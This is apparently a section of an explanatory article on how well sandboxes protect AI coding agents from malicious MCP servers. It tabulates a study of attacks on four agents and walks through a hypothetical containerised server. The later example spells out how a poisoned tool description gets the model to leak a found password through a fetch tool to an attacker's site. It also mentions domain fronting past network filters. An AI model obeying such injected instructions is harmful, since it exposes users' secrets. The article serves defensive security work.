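This arrangement keeps sign-in tokens and keys away from the agent, which is useful if the model follows an injected instruction. It does much less against a malicious server, which may have more access than the agent. By default, the agent can search the user's registered servers and attach one during a session. A poisoned description could therefore lead a sandboxed model to use a server that runs outside the sandbox and was registered for another task. Users can prevent this by naming the permitted servers when they create the sandbox.

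### How four agents held up

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) tests OpenClaw and three similar agents. IronClaw emphasizes security and runs its own tools as WebAssembly, but not those it reaches through MCP servers. Nanobot has a small core program and an optional Linux sandbox, which the researchers enabled. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container with filtered network access.

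The researchers installed each agent in a virtual machine, which they restored to the same clean state before every test. They monitored the machine's kernel to detect forbidden file writes, even if the agent later reversed them. The attacker either sent the agent messages or supplied a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful if any of three attempts worked.

| Type of attack | Number tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
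|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting tool calls or downloading more code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Crossing between users, sessions or skills | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching protected files, settings or secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contacting outsiders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tampering with logs or evading audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The third row is the best evidence that sandboxes work. OpenClaw, which doesn't use one by default, failed all five tests of protected files, settings and secrets. The other three agents together failed only 2 of 15. One of those failures let the attacker change IronClaw's configuration, and the other revealed NemoClaw's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

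NemoClaw's other results show the limits of putting the whole agent in one sandbox. It failed all five tests of separation between users, sessions and skills, because all of them shared one container. It was the only agent to block requests to arbitrary websites, but it still sent unauthorized messages through its chat service, which the container had to allow for the agent to be useful.

The counts don't measure how often attacks succeed, and they don't rank the agents fairly, because some attacks didn't apply to agents that lacked the relevant feature. Pirch and colleagues didn't test poisoned MCP descriptions. When they repeated the IronClaw tests with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, most of the attacks still worked, some after being reworded, which suggests that the weaknesses lay mainly in the software around the model.

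### A malicious server in a container

Suppose a developer installs a local server that checks a project's software packages for known flaws. It has to read the project's files and look up each package in an online database. The developer doesn't fully trust the server, so they run it in a container.

Suppose a developer runs a malicious MCP server for a database in a container. The settings follow *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which recommends read-only files, a list of approved network addresses, limits on computing resources and no credentials from the host computer. The container can read the project folder but not change it, and it has no access to the developer's home directory. A filter outside the container allows connections only to the database. These limits need to be in place before the host starts the server to get the tool list, because the malicious code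 runs as soon as the server starts.

| What the code tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the developer's SSH key | Fails, because the home directory isn't in the container |
| Copy passwords from environment variables | Finds none, because the developer passed none in |
| Upload the project to the attacker's website | Fails, because the filter blocks the address |
| Add a second server to the project's configuration | Fails, because the folder is read-only |
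| Start a background program | Works, but the program has the same limits and stops with the container |

The container has prevented the most serious damage, but the server can still do the following:

- **Read the whole project.** This includes unpublished code and any passwords that developers have left in its files.
- **Send data to the permitted address.** This works if the database accepts public submissions. A filter that checks only the name of the requested site may also miss domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted site but reaches another one behind the same provider. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's own filter has this weakness by default.
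- **Give false answers.** The server can report that a dangerous package is safe, and the developer may then install it.
- **Attack the container itself.** A flaw in the shared kernel could let the server out. A virtual machine would make this harder.
- **Write to the model.** The server has to return a tool list and results, and both can contain instructions.

The last of these can defeat the network limit. Suppose the developer has also connected `fetch_url`, which runs outside the container. The malicious server finds a password in the project and includes it in a tool result as a "report number". Its description includes an instruction to confirm each report by requesting a page on the attacker's website with that number in the address. If the model complies, `fetch_url` sends out the password that the network limit kept the server from sending.

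### What a sandbox can't hold back

A sandbox is a good defence against code that runs during enumeration. It would have limited the damage from Santilli's launch command, and from OpenClaw's workspace plugins if OpenClaw itself had been sandboxed.

Whether a sandbox protects against poisoned descriptions depends on which processes run inside it. In the arithmetic demonstration, putting the server in a container would not have protected the private files, because the server's code only added numbers and Cursor's own tools read the files. Running the whole session in a sandbox without access to the home directory would have protected the SSH key, because Cursor couldn't have read it.

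Even a sandbox around the whole session has to let the agent use the services it needs. Anthropic offers a partial remedy for Claude Code, in which a sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of a real key. When the command contacts an approved site, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the key. This prevents a malicious command from stealing the key, but the command can still use the key through the proxy, for example to delete the user's data on the approved site.

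The NSA recommends dividing tools into zones by the data they handle, so that tools for public information, such as weather, stay apart from those with access to health or financial records. It also advises sending outgoing connections through a filter that permits only specific addresses. If the zones shared a model context, a poisoned description in one could still affect how the model uses tools in another.

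Pirch and colleagues propose a finer division, in which each tool call gets a fresh context containing only the data it needs, much as an operating system gives each program its own memory. They found no deliberate attempt at this in any of the four agents. Separate contexts would keep one tool's results from influencing the next call, but some model would still have to read the descriptions of all the available tools to choose between them.
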